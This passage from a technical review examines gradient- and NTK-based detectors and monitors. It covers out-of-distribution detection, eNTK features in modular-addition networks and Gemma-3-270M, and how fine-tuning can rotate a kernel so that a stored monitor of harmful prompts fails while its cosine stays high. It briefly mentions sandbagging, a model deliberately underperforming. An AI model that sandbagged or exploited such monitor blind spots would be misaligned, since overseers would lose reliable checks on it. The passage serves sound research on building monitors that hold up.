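GradNorm used the size of a gradient, while more recent detectors use curvature, sensitivity, dimension or Fisher information. None of the four examples below trains a classifier on labelled gradient directions, so they don't test that approach. They can still show whether researchers now compare their scores with gradient-free versions.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, began with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For a CIFAR-10 network its largest eigenvalue was about 203 on familiar images, 1,228 on unfamiliar images of similar content and 3,417 on very different ones. Computing it for every input would be expensive. Their detector, FOLD, therefore uses the second derivatives of the energy score with respect to the final activations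 h, which are Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W. The matrix in the middle is the factor Q from the Fisher information matrix. The score is the trace of the whole expression,

Σₖ pₖ‖wₖ‖² − ‖Σₖ pₖwₖ‖²,

which is the variance of the class weight vectors wₖ under the predicted probabilities. It is near zero when the model is confident and large when the model is torn between classes with very different weight vectors. FOLD first divides h by a power of its own length, which makes the predictions less extreme. All of this takes about as long as a forward pass and involves no backpropagation.

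Park and colleagues report comparisons that come close to a control, and these leave only a modest role for curvature. They applied the same rescaling to the model's highest output probability, the simplest score, and got an AUROC of 0.919 on CIFAR-10 and 0.883 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 0.924 and 0.887 for FOLD. They also tried second derivatives with respect to the logits, whose trace is Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), the output factor of ExGrad. This did as well as FOLD on CIFAR-10 but fell to 0.864 on the ImageNet subset, so the class weight vectors seem to add something when there are many classes. Averaged over four benchmarks, FOLD had an AUROC of 0.872 and the best earlier method 0.863. FOLD lost this lead when an automatic procedure chose the amount of rescaling from familiar images alone.

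Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, differentiate with respect to activations instead of weights. They find the 5% of activations to which the predicted class's logit is most sensitive, set them to zero and compute the energy score from the altered logits. The idea is that the model's confidence in an unfamiliar image often depends on a few accidental activations. On CIFAR-100, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the method accepted 23.2% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 28.3% for the best competing method.

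When the activations feed directly into a linear final layer, however, the gradient of logit c is the weight vector w_c. This gradient is the same for every image with that predicted class, so a stored list of the largest weights for each class would identify the same activations without a backward pass. The ablation compares three ways of altering the activations and two sizes for the altered set, but it always uses the gradient to select the set. Zeroing random activations, or the largest ones, would show whether selecting by gradient matters. The ablation also gives 25.8% for what appears to be the default setting, while the main results give 23.2%.

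*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) detects adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. The method estimates the intrinsic dimension of a set of gradients, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring gradients differ. It flags a new image as adversarial if adding the image's gradient to a reference set of clean ones moves the estimate outside set limits. On CIFAR-10 it caught between 92.7% and 100% of the images produced by five attacks, compared with between 77.9% and 86.9% for the best of ten earlier detectors. But the limits are the 10th and 90th percentiles for clean images, so about a fifth of clean images should trigger false alarms.

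A more basic problem is that the gradients are computed with the correct label. Most of the experiments use only last-layer gradients, which are close to zero when the model predicts that label and grow when an attack changes the prediction. A deployed monitor does not have the correct label, and one that did could catch a successful attack by comparing the label with the prediction. Razmjoo and colleagues found that the norm of the gradients separated clean from attacked images less well than their dimension did, so the effect may not be due only to gradient length. They did not estimate the dimension of the activations for comparison, though an earlier detector by Ma and colleagues uses it.

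*OOD Detection with Immature Models* (Montazeran and Köthe, 2025) presents the only one of the four methods that requires a backward pass through many layers. The method uses GLOW, a generative model of images, and differentiates the log-likelihood of the image itself, so it needs no stand-in label. It starts from the whitened gradient of the Fisher kernel but, like most uses of that kernel, replaces the Fisher matrix with the identity, and it takes the length of the gradient in each layer. For each layer, it fits a normal distribution to the logarithm of that length on familiar images, then adds up how improbable a new image's values are across layers. In effect, this scales each layer separately without rescaling the directions within it.

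The experiments compared fully trained models with ones at an early stage of training. A model trained on house numbers detected single images from four other datasets with an AUROC between 0.956 and 0.985 after 10 epochs (passes through the training data). After 250 epochs, the range was 0.909 to 0.938. The best stopping point varied by dataset, and a developer with no unfamiliar images to test on would have trouble finding it. A model trained on CIFAR-10 did much worse. When fully trained, it scored 0.680 on traffic signs and 0.414 on faces, the latter below chance.

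The gradients beat the likelihood, which is the gradient-free comparison here. On the traffic signs, the fully trained CIFAR-10 model's likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.550. But the likelihood is a single number, while the gradient score combines one number from every layer. The size of the activations in every layer would be a closer comparison, and it also enters the size of each gradient through the outer product. Montazeran and Köthe believe their scores respond mainly to colours and textures, which activation sizes might well capture too.

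## Kernel features in modular-addition networks and Gemma-3-270M

The experiments on image classifiers measured how well gradients separate pictures, but nobody knew exactly which features those networks had learned. Lin begins instead with small networks whose algorithm researchers have already worked out, and asks whether the top eigenvectors of the eNTK (those with the largest eigenvalues) match the features in that algorithm.

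A match would help a gradient monitor, because a large eigenvalue makes a pattern easy to learn from labels. If a monitor fits its labels by kernel regression with a penalty ρ on the size of its weights, it reproduces a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of any label pattern that lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. With ρ = 10, this fraction is 91% when λ = 100 and 9% when λ = 1.

The theory of lazy training does not guarantee a match, since these networks train far outside the lazy regime. Lin starts from the empirical NTK hypothesis, a conjecture that the kernel-regression formula can still approximate such networks with the kernel from the end of training. According to *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, researchers have confirmed the hypothesis in some cases but don't know when it holds in general.

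### Computing eNTK features

The rule score(x) = Σᵢ ψ(xᵢ) K(xᵢ, x) turns an eigenvector ψ into a score for any input. For the toy network's eigenvector, (1, 2), the rule gives input 1 a score of 13 + 2·26 = 65 and input 2 a score of 26 + 2·52 = 130, which are the eigenvector's entries times 65. Input 3, which is not in the dataset, gets 39 + 2·78 = 195, which continues the pattern because it equals 3 times 65.

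An eNTK feature is thus a linear gradient monitor that is not trained on labels. Its weight direction is a = Σᵢ ψ(xᵢ) g(xᵢ), where g is the gradient.

When a network has several outputs, the eigenvectors of the full kernel give a separate score to every combination of input and output. Lin used the full kernel for one early experiment, but for modular addition used a reduced kernel whose eigenvectors give each input a single score.

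For a language model, the gradients are much larger than the kernel. A kernel over 1,024 inputs with one output each has about a million entries, but computing it directly takes 1,024 gradients, which for Gemma-3-270M contain about 276 billion numbers in total. Lin instead used Lanczos iteration, which finds the top eigenvectors of a matrix using only the matrix's products with vectors.

Since K = JJᵀ, such a product takes two steps. Multiplying a vector u by Jᵀ gives the gradient of the weighted sum Σᵢ uᵢ f(xᵢ), which backpropagation can accumulate batch by batch. Multiplying that gradient by J gives the change in each output when the weights move along it, which forward-mode differentiation computes. On the toy network, u = (1, 0) becomes (3, 2) after the first step and (13, 26) after the second. This is a multiple of the eigenvector (1, 2), so one product is enough to find the eigenvector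 without forming the kernel.

The toy kernel has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and larger kernels need more matrix-vector products. Lanczos iteration starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies by K. After each product, it subtracts the components along the earlier vectors and rescales the remainder to length 1. After m products, an m-by-m matrix describes how K acts on these m vectors. The eigenvectors of this small matrix are easy to compute, and the top ones can be converted into approximate top eigenvectors of K.

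### The modular-addition task and its Fourier solution

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. With p = 29, the numbers run from 0 to 28, and 20 + 15 = 35 wraps round to 6. The network receives the two numbers to add, a and b, as lists of 29 entries, each with a 1 at the number's position and zeros elsewhere, and has one output for each possible answer. A researcher can train it on some of the 841 possible pairs and test it on the others.

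Small networks trained on this task often show grokking. They fit all the training pairs early but fail on the held-out pairs until much later, when test accuracy rises steeply, often to 100%. Lin used the two-layer network (an MLP with one hidden layer) from *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023), with 512 hidden units that each square their input. With p = 29, it grokked around epoch 90.

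Gromov also wrote down weights that solve the task. Each hidden unit has a frequency k, and with ω = 2πk/p it computes cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are phases that shift the waves. Squaring this gives

1 + ½cos(2ωa + 2φ₁) + ½cos(2ωb + 2φ₂) + cos(ω(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(ω(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

The squaring creates a wave in the sum a + b, along with a by-product in the difference a − b. The unit's weight to answer c is a wave in c with phase φ₁ + φ₂, so its contribution to that answer contains cos(ω(a+b−c)). The remaining terms have random phases and cancel across hidden units. Over the 14 distinct frequencies, these cosines add up to 14 for the correct answer and −½ for every wrong one.

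Training finds nearly the same solution. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 512-unit ReLU network with p = 23 in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. Each unit settled on a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies. Replacing the ReLU with a square after training left accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with a cube cut accuracy to 3.6%. This supports the Fourier account of how these networks add, because an even function such as the square produces the sum wave, while an odd one such as the cube does not contribute to it in the same way.

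### Features at initialization and features from training

Lin computed the MLP's eNTK on the pairs and found one large leading eigenvalue, followed by a block of 56 similar eigenvalues, a sharp drop, a second block of 56, and another drop. The known features form four families: waves in a, in b, in a + b and in a − b. Each family has 28 members, a cosine and a sine at each of 14 frequencies, so two families together have as many members as one block has eigenvalues.

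Lin tested whether a block matched a family of waves by adding up the squared inner products between the block's eigenvectors and the family's waves, all scaled to length 1. The total is 28 if the block contains the whole family. The expected total for 56 random directions in a space of 841 dimensions is 56 × 28/841 = 1.86, and Lin's random vectors scored about 1.8. The block with the larger eigenvalues, here called the input block, scored 27.54 with the waves in a and 0.13 with the sum waves. The other block, here called the sum block, scored 26.53 with the sum waves and 0.27 with the waves in a. The waves in b belong to the input block, and the difference waves belong to the sum block.

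Fourteen cosines and fourteen sines can be combined into any function of a number from 0 to 28 whose average is zero, so these scores are not specific to waves. An overlap near 28 with the waves in a means that the block contains every such function of a alone, wavy or not. The eigenvalues within a block are almost equal, so the computed eigenvectors are arbitrary mixtures. Lin recovered individual waves by sorting the directions by how smoothly they vary as a and b move around a circle, which requires knowing that the inputs lie on one. A monitor trained on labels would not need this step, because it can give the directions in a block any weights.

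Lin also used the scoring rule to interpret single directions without a list of known features. Lin started with random noise as the input and used gradient ascent to raise its score for a direction for waves in b. For a direction of frequency k, the resulting input had k peaks across the entries for b.

The input block is present before any training, and the kernel's formula explains why. Write wₖ for the weights entering hidden unit k and vₖ for its weight to the chosen answer. The two layers contribute

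K₁(x, x′) = 4 (x·x′) Σₖ vₖ² (wₖ·x)(wₖ·x′),

K₂(x, x′) = Σₖ (wₖ·x)² (wₖ·x′)².

The factor x·x′ compares the raw inputs. It is 2 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share a or share b, and 0 otherwise. Lin traces the input block to this factor, and averaging over random starting weights makes the argument exact. The sum in K₁ is then also proportional to x·x′, so K₁ is a constant times (x·x′)², which takes the values 4, 1 and 0. K₂ is a constant plus a multiple of (x·x′)².

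Any function h(a) with average zero is an eigenvector of the matrix (x·x′)² with eigenvalue 31. When the matrix is applied to h, the identical pair contributes 4h(a), the 28 other pairs with the same a contribute 28h(a), and the 28 other pairs with the same b contribute −h(a), because the values of h over all a add up to zero. There are 28 independent functions like this for a and 28 for b. The constant function has eigenvalue 60, and the other 784 directions have eigenvalue 2. The calculation gives the leading eigenvalue and the block of 56 without using modular addition.

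A monitor restricted to the input block could not learn to flag pairs whose sum is 6. Its score would have the form h₁(a) + h₂(b), and each a has exactly one b that makes the sum 6, so the pairs it should flag would have the same average score as all pairs. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved a broader result about kernels that, like this one, do not change when the numbers are relabelled. Unless such a kernel method trains on at least a fixed fraction of all pairs, its expected squared error is at least half that of always answering zero. They also measured the eNTK during training and found that it barely changed until the network had fitted the training pairs, then changed drastically.

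The sum block appears during training. Lin leaves its derivation for later work, but putting Gromov's weights into K₂ gives a likely explanation. Averaging products of the squared activations over random phases leaves waves in a + b and a − b with a coefficient of ½ each, and waves in 2a and 2b with ⅛ each. The sum and difference features therefore have four times the eigenvalue of the input features in this layer's kernel. K₂ is the inner product of two inputs' hidden activations, so finding the sum block shouldn't require gradients. A principal component analysis (PCA) of those activations, without subtracting the mean, should find it too.

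In an early version of the paper, Lin reported that the sum block's eigenvalues jumped at grokking, while its directions began to match the sum and difference waves well before then and continued to match them more closely afterwards. In the revised version, Lin reports that this alignment rises fastest near the onset of grokking. Networks with p = 19, 23 and 31 also developed two blocks of the expected size.

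Theorists are still working out why training produces these features. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) argues that results like Lin's show that the features change but not why, and derives an equation linking the task-related part of the kernel to the network's remaining errors. He et al. show that, from a small random initialization, frequencies compete within each hidden unit, and the one that wins starts out larger and with better-matched phases in the two layers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) instead tries to derive the Fourier modes from the training data, without assuming that they matter.

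Earlier versions of Lin's paper included another experiment in which the input encoding may have helped. It used toy models of superposition, which must reconstruct 50 features from fewer hidden units. If a network could reconstruct n features, the kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first n eigenvectors and again after the first 50. Once Lin rescaled the gradients by each feature's importance in the training loss, the eigenvectors matched the individual features. But each feature is one coordinate of the input, and this kernel's formula also contains x·x′. The 50 features include some that the network failed to reconstruct, so the drop after 50 can't be evidence of what the network learned.

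A natural check for a gradient monitor is to compute the same scores on a copy of the model with random weights. Two prompts that share many words could have similar gradients even in an untrained language model, for the same reason that two pairs sharing a number do here. If the monitor worked nearly as well on the random copy, its accuracy would come mostly from the wording of the prompts.

### A one-layer Transformer

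A Transformer trained on the same task is a stricter test because it uses only a few of the possible frequencies. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* and found that it converts addition into rotation about a circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda, Chan and colleagues saw three to eight frequencies, whereas one-layer MLPs use all of the possible ones.

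Lin trained a one-layer Transformer on half of the pairs for p = 29. The embedding matrix turns each number into a vector, and its Fourier transform showed two key frequencies, 1 and 12. The relevant family now has four waves, a cosine and a sine at each key frequency. An overlap close to 4 would mean that the kernel had singled out these frequencies from the 14 available.

The eigenvalues of different layers differed by orders of magnitude, so Lin computed a separate kernel for each layer. In the attention block and in both matrices of the MLP layer, the top five directions had an overlap of 3.86 to 3.90 with the input waves. In the unembedding matrix, which produces the logits, the top five had an overlap of 3.97 with the sum waves. The next four directions of the MLP's output matrix also overlapped with the sum waves, by 3.94. Random vectors scored at most 0.16. The locations of these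 features match the algorithm, which encodes the inputs first and combines them later.

Lin repeated the experiment with four more random seeds, stopping each run after 4,000 epochs. The table gives the overlap between the top unembedding directions and the sum waves.

| Test accuracy | Key frequencies | Overlap with sum waves | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.0% | 4 | 4.36 of 8 | 55% |
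| 91.9% | 3 | 4.26 of 6 | 71% |
| 96.9% | 4 | 6.41 of 8 | 80% |
| 100% | 2 | 3.94 of 4 | 99% |

The match was closer in runs where the network had learned the task better, although four runs are too few to establish a general relationship. The sharp drops between eigenvalues did not appear consistently in these runs, so a researcher who didn't already know the number of key frequencies would have trouble telling how many directions to keep.

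This experiment is good evidence that eNTK features can follow what a network has learned, but weak evidence that gradients are needed to find it. The unembedding matrix is the last layer, so for a fixed output its kernel is only an inner product of activations. Lin's formulas give the MLP's output matrix a kernel of the same form, times a constant. PCA on those activations, again without subtracting the mean, would give the same directions. The other two kernels involve error signals that vary between inputs, but their top directions contained only the input waves.

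### Grammatical features in Gemma-3-270M

Google's Gemma-3-270M is a more realistic test, but nobody has a complete account of the features it uses, so Lin used grammatical labels as a substitute. The dataset had 1,024 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and 14 automatically generated labels. Eight were parts of speech, such as noun and pronoun, and six were properties such as past tense and plural. In the examples Lin prints, the part-of-speech label describes the next word. For instance, a passage ending in "a pear fell from the" continues with "tree", a noun.

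For each layer, Lin computed the top 25 eNTK directions and, for comparison, the top 25 principal components of the activations. Lin scored each method on a label by the AUROC of its best direction. The eNTK scored higher on 13 of the 14 labels. For nouns, it reached 0.994, compared with 0.964 for the principal components. The exception was third person, where the eNTK scored 0.841 and the principal components scored 0.859.

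Three more random draws of the dataset gave a similar but less one-sided result. The eNTK won on all 14 labels in one draw, on 11 of 14 in another and on 11 of 13 in the last, where infinitives were too rare to include. Its average advantage across the three was about 0.03. It lost on punctuation (in two draws), conjunctions, third person and plurals. The best eNTK directions always came from the upper part of the network, between layers 11 and 17.

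Each score is inflated because it comes from the best of 450 directions, 25 in each of 18 layers. For a label with 30 positive examples, the best of 450 unrelated directions would reach an AUROC of about 0.66 by chance. All the eNTK scores in the repeated draws were above 0.75, so the associations are real. The PCA scores were picked from the same number of candidates, so the comparison with eNTK is fair.

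The comparison is weak evidence about whether a gradient monitor would beat a trained activation probe. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, without labels. A probe uses labels to learn how to combine all the activations, so it can detect a feature that varies too little to appear in the top 25 components. A fair test, as with the image classifiers, would train the same classifier on gradients and on activations. It should also include the model's output probabilities, because the total probability on nouns is an obvious predictor of whether a noun comes next.

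A high AUROC also does not show that the model uses the direction. Every eNTK feature corresponds to a direction in weight space, so one could test this by moving the weights slightly along the noun direction. If the probability of nouns changed much more than that of other words, the direction would specifically affect the model's behaviour. Correlation with the noun label alone does not show whether the direction reflects grammar or something that accompanies it, such as a passage ending in "the".

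Harmful requests would be harder to find this way than nouns. If n inputs share a gradient component of squared length s, and that component is independent of everything else, the corresponding eigenvalue is n·s. In a dataset with 500 passages before nouns and 10 harmful ones, equally strong components would give the noun feature an eigenvalue 50 times as large, and the harmfulness feature might not rank in the top 25. A developer could add more harmful examples to the dataset, but choosing them would require labels, which a supervised monitor could use directly.

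No published follow-up has tested eNTK features on harmful prompts or backdoors. In July 2026 the research organisation Principles of Intelligence, which supported Lin's work when it was called PIBBSS, listed the paper among the recent work of a new interpretability group. The organisation's *Introducing PIRAMID* describes plans to test the group's tools on practical tasks, including backdoor detection and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

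## How far the kernel moves when a language model is fine-tuned

Lin computed eNTK features on fixed, trained networks, but developers keep fine-tuning deployed language models for new tasks and releasing new versions. A developer who has fitted a gradient monitor to one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) would like to use it on the next without labelling prompts again. Whether this works depends on how much the gradients have changed and which part of the old monitor the developer keeps.

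| What the developer keeps | Score on the new checkpoint | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The direction a | a·g(x), with g from the new checkpoint | The gradients themselves |
| The coefficients αᵢ | Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), with K recomputed | The kernel |
| Only the labelled prompts | The output of a newly fitted classifier | The kernel's ability to separate the labels |

Keeping the stored direction a takes the least computation but is the most fragile option. In the toy network f(x) = v·w·x with v = 2 and w = 3, changing the sign of both weights leaves every output and the kernel, (v² + w²)·x·x′, unchanged. But the gradient of input 1 goes from (3, 2) to (−3, −2), so the direction a = (3, 2), which used to give input 3 a score of 39, now gives it −39. Recomputing the training gradients turns a into (−3, −2) and restores the score. Fine-tuning is unlikely to flip signs like this, but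 measuring the kernel alone can't show that a stored direction still works.

Most researchers measure kernel change by the cosine between the old and new kernel matrices on the same inputs, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers:

cos(K₀, K₁) = Σᵢⱼ K₀(xᵢ, xⱼ) K₁(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (‖K₀‖·‖K₁‖).

Here ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. Scaling the whole kernel doesn't affect the cosine. If every gradient doubled in length, the kernel would quadruple and the cosine would still be 1, but scores computed with a stored direction would double. The monitor would rank prompts in the same order, but its old threshold would flag the wrong share of them.

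### Earlier findings on kernel change

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel of ResNet20, an image classifier, through 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed rapidly for two or three epochs and then at a slow, steady rate that never reached zero. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so a falling learning rate does not explain the slowdown.

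They also interrupted normal training at different points and continued with a linearized copy of the network, whose kernel cannot change. Switching at epoch 3 or 4 cut the error to a third or less of the initial kernel's error, and switching between epochs 30 and 90 matched full training. The network therefore acquires much of its useful kernel early. The kernel keeps changing slowly afterwards, and these changes can accumulate between checkpoints that are far apart.

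Fine-tuning begins long after this early phase. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) examined whether fine-tuning resembles lazy training. They define kernel behaviour by two conditions. The first is that each step changes the output by roughly the first-order prediction. The second, which a stored direction depends on, is that the gradient on any fixed input stays roughly what it was before training.

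In experiments on 14 language tasks, how the task was posed affected whether fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour. One setup had the model fill in a blank, as in "This is [MASK]", and compared its logits for words such as "great" and "terrible". This often led to kernel behaviour, though not on every task. The other setup added a new classifier layer on top of the model, and there the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) did not perform well.

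They argue that a good prompt makes the task resemble what the model learned in pretraining, so its answers are already nearly right. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is then small, and the weights do not have to move far. Chizat and colleagues' criterion for lazy training supports this conclusion.

### Recent measurements on language models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, wanted to use the kernel to choose extra training data. This is practical only if the kernel at the start of fine-tuning remains a good guide later. They call a model "NTK-like" if the cosine between its initial kernel and its kernel at every later point stays above 1 − ε, for some small ε. They fine-tuned two models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. The table gives the cosine after ten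 epochs, averaged over three runs.

| Training task | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Financial sentiment | 0.9991 | 0.9973 |
| Medical questions | 0.9938 | 0.9789 |
| Legal inference | 0.9994 | 0.9991 |
| Depression diagnosis | 0.9983 | 0.9978 |

Training all the weights moved the kernel further. On the financial task, the cosine after ten epochs was 0.9961 for Llama, 0.9853 for Qwen, 0.9979 for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 0.9883 for Hermes3-8B. Longer training made little difference. After 50 epochs, Llama's cosine was between 0.9983 and 0.9989 at every setting where training did not diverge.

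The kernel did not always move smoothly. In one LoRA run on the financial task, Llama's cosine dropped to 0.959 after the first epoch and was back at 0.999 after the second. A monitor could therefore work on the final checkpoint and fail on one from the middle of training.

Wang and colleagues found that the kernel's size changes while its direction stays stable. In their theory, this is a change in learning speed, because a larger kernel makes the model learn faster along the same path. A monitor's developer would have to reset the monitor's threshold when the kernel's size changes.

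Their kernel approximates the standard one using the gradient of the summed logits, and the entries of the two kernels had a rank correlation of at least 0.95. To compare training methods, they computed it on 100 examples from the financial task, the same kind of text the models were training on, so these results don't show what happened to the gradients of other prompts.

A high cosine also does not mean the model's behaviour is unchanged. In the paper's main experiments, three epochs of fine-tuning on 1,000 domain examples cut Llama's accuracy on a contract-reading test from 69.9% to 41.1%. The cosine for the legal task after three epochs was 0.9996. The two figures may come from different runs, but they suggest a model can get much worse at a task while its kernel on that task hardly changes direction.

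In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, Kowsher and Chen (2026) measured both weights and kernels in LLaMA-3-8B. They propose saving memory by sending gradients through only some of the tokens in each training text. When they fine-tuned the model on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, no group of weights moved by more than 1.1% of its original size on average. The attention layers' value and output matrices moved most, and their query and key matrices least.

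They then compared kernels before and after fine-tuning through the last 100 tokens, at four depths and five token positions. On BoolQ the cosine ranged from 0.955 to 0.990, with a median of 0.980, and was highest near the end of the text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, it was lower, ranging from 0.921 to 0.972 after one epoch, with a median of 0.942. Three more epochs changed none of these figures by more than 0.002.

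Nearly all the change in the kernel happened in the first epoch. If this pattern is general, a developer would learn more from testing a monitor soon after fine-tuning starts than from waiting until the end. Training the same way on ARC-Challenge raised the model's accuracy there from 44% to 76%, yet the kernel settled at a cosine of about 0.94.

These cosines are not directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because Kowsher and Chen appear to have built their matrices from hidden states, the activations inside the model, rather than from full parameter gradients. Their measurements therefore leave out the error signals, the other factor in a layer's gradient kernel. The error signals could have changed more or less than the hidden states did.

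A training run on images gives weaker evidence that kernels settle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, trained a vision transformer from scratch for 800 epochs and tracked its kernel on ten training examples. The kernel's distance from the limit their theory predicts fell sharply within 50 epochs. In the plotted matrices, the kernel looks almost the same from epoch 219 onwards.

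This experiment did not involve fine-tuning. A colour plot of a symmetric ten-by-ten matrix, which has only 55 distinct entries, could easily hide slow changes in the weaker eigenvectors. The learning rate also declined after epoch 40, which would by itself slow the kernel's changes. Fort and colleagues used a constant learning rate, so their run is a better test of whether a kernel stops changing, and their kernel kept changing.

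### A penalty that keeps the weights near their start

A developer who wants to keep using a monitor could also restrict the fine-tuning. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add the penalty (β/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the vector of starting weights. It pulls the weights back towards θ₀ more strongly the further they move. For squared error and very small steps, they prove that

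‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2L · ‖f₀ − Y‖ · (1 − e^(−βt))/β,

where L limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights, f₀ − Y is the initial error and t is the training time. Without a penalty the last factor is simply t, so the bound grows for as long as training continues. With β = 5 the factor never exceeds 0.2.

They also bound the difference between the fine-tuned model and its linearized version. That bound keeps growing with training time even with a penalty, so it guarantees little about very long runs.

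They tested the idea by using LoRA to fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, on CoLA, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, and SST-2, which involves classifying sentiment. In the table, "distance" is how far the trained weights moved and "gap" is the difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized models.

| Penalty β | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
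|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The penalty reliably kept the weights closer to their starting values, and accuracy fell little up to β = 10. Its effect on linearity was less consistent. On SST-2, a penalty of 1 reduced the weights' distance from their starting values by almost 80% but left a larger gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation than no penalty did. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that stronger penalties bring the two models closer, which is true of the strongest ones they tried. They computed the kernel before fine-tuning but did not measure how it changed under the penalty, so whether such a penalty would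 preserve a gradient monitor remains untested.

### What a high cosine guarantees

Suppose the cosine between the old and new kernels is c. Multiply K₁ by the number s that brings it as close as possible to K₀, and call the remaining difference E = sK₁ − K₀. By Pythagoras, its size is

‖E‖ = √(1 − c²) · ‖K₀‖.

If the kernels before and after fine-tuning have a cosine of 0.999, they differ by 4.5% of the kernel's size. At a cosine of 0.98, they differ by 20%. Kowsher and Chen found a median cosine of 0.98 on BoolQ, although the weights had moved by about 1% or less. They note that small weight changes can rotate a kernel.

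The Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result about symmetric matrices, limits how far a single eigenvector can turn. Let v be an eigenvector of K₀ with length 1 and eigenvalue λ, and let θ now stand for the angle between v and the corresponding eigenvector of sK₁. If δ is the distance from λ to the nearest of sK₁'s other eigenvalues, then

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/δ.

The proof starts from K₀v = λv, which gives (sK₁ − λ)v = Ev. The part of v perpendicular to the new eigenvector has length sin θ, and sK₁ − λ multiplies that length by at least δ. The length of Ev is therefore at least δ sin θ and at most ‖E‖.

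An eNTK feature is thus safe if the kernel's change is small compared with the gap between its eigenvalue and the neighbouring ones. The cosine contains no information about this gap. Take a kernel with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.9, and suppose that training rotates the last two eigenvectors by 45 degrees and changes nothing else. In the basis of the original eigenvectors, the kernels are

K₀ = ((100, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0.9)),

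K₁ = ((100, 0, 0), (0, 0.95, 0.05), (0, 0.05, 0.95)).

The products of the two kernels' corresponding entries sum to 10,000 + 0.95 + 0.855 = 10,001.805. Each kernel has a squared norm of 10,000 + 1 + 0.81 = 10,001.81, so their cosine is 10,001.805 / 10,001.81, or about 0.9999995.

If the second eigenvector had picked out harmful prompts and the third had picked out long ones, each new eigenvector would be an equal mixture of the two. The theorem allows this because the change stretches any vector by a factor of at most 0.071 and the gap is 0.1, so sin θ can be as large as 0.71, the sine of 45 degrees. The first eigenvector has a gap of about 99 and could have turned by no more than 0.04 degrees.

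This rotation would hardly affect a monitor trained on labels. Suppose the monitor's coefficients α lie along the old second eigenvector, v₂. Its scores on the training prompts were K₀α = v₂, and on the new checkpoint they are K₁α = 0.95v₂ + 0.05v₃, which is nearly the same. In general, the scores change by Eα. If α lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the change is at most ‖E‖/λ of the original scores, or about 7% here. A supervised monitor therefore needs a large eigenvalue but not a gap between eigenvalues, because it can use any mixture of neighbouring eigenvectors.

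A supervised monitor can fail completely even when the cosine stays high. For example, a set of 100 prompts might have a harmful group and a harmless group of equal size, each with equal numbers of long and short prompts, and all the gradients might share a large component. Before fine-tuning, the kernel is 1 for two prompts from the same group and 0.8 for a harmful and a harmless one. After fine-tuning, it is 1 for two prompts of similar length and 0.8 for a long and a short one.

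The new kernel contains no information about harm, so even a newly fitted classifier could do no better than chance. Yet the cosine between the two kernels is 0.81/0.82 = 0.988, higher than the 0.985 that Wang and colleagues measured for Qwen after full fine-tuning. There is no evidence that Qwen's kernel changed in this way, but a cosine of 0.985 does not rule it out.

The shared component hides the change. Subtracting the average gradient from every gradient before computing the kernels lowers the cosine in this example from 0.988 to 0. Real kernels may well have the same problem. Kowsher and Chen calculated an effective rank, the sum of a kernel's eigenvalues divided by the largest, and found values between 1.5 and 5.2 in three language models. The largest eigenvalue therefore made up between 19% and 67% of the total. It has even more weight in the cosine, which depends on squared eigenvalues.

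Together, the two formulas give the smallest gap for which the theorem guarantees that an eNTK feature turns by less than 30 degrees. The next table lists this gap as a share of ‖K₀‖.

| Measurement | Cosine | Change in kernel | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LoRA, financial task | 0.9991 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning, financial task | 0.9853 | 17% | 34% |
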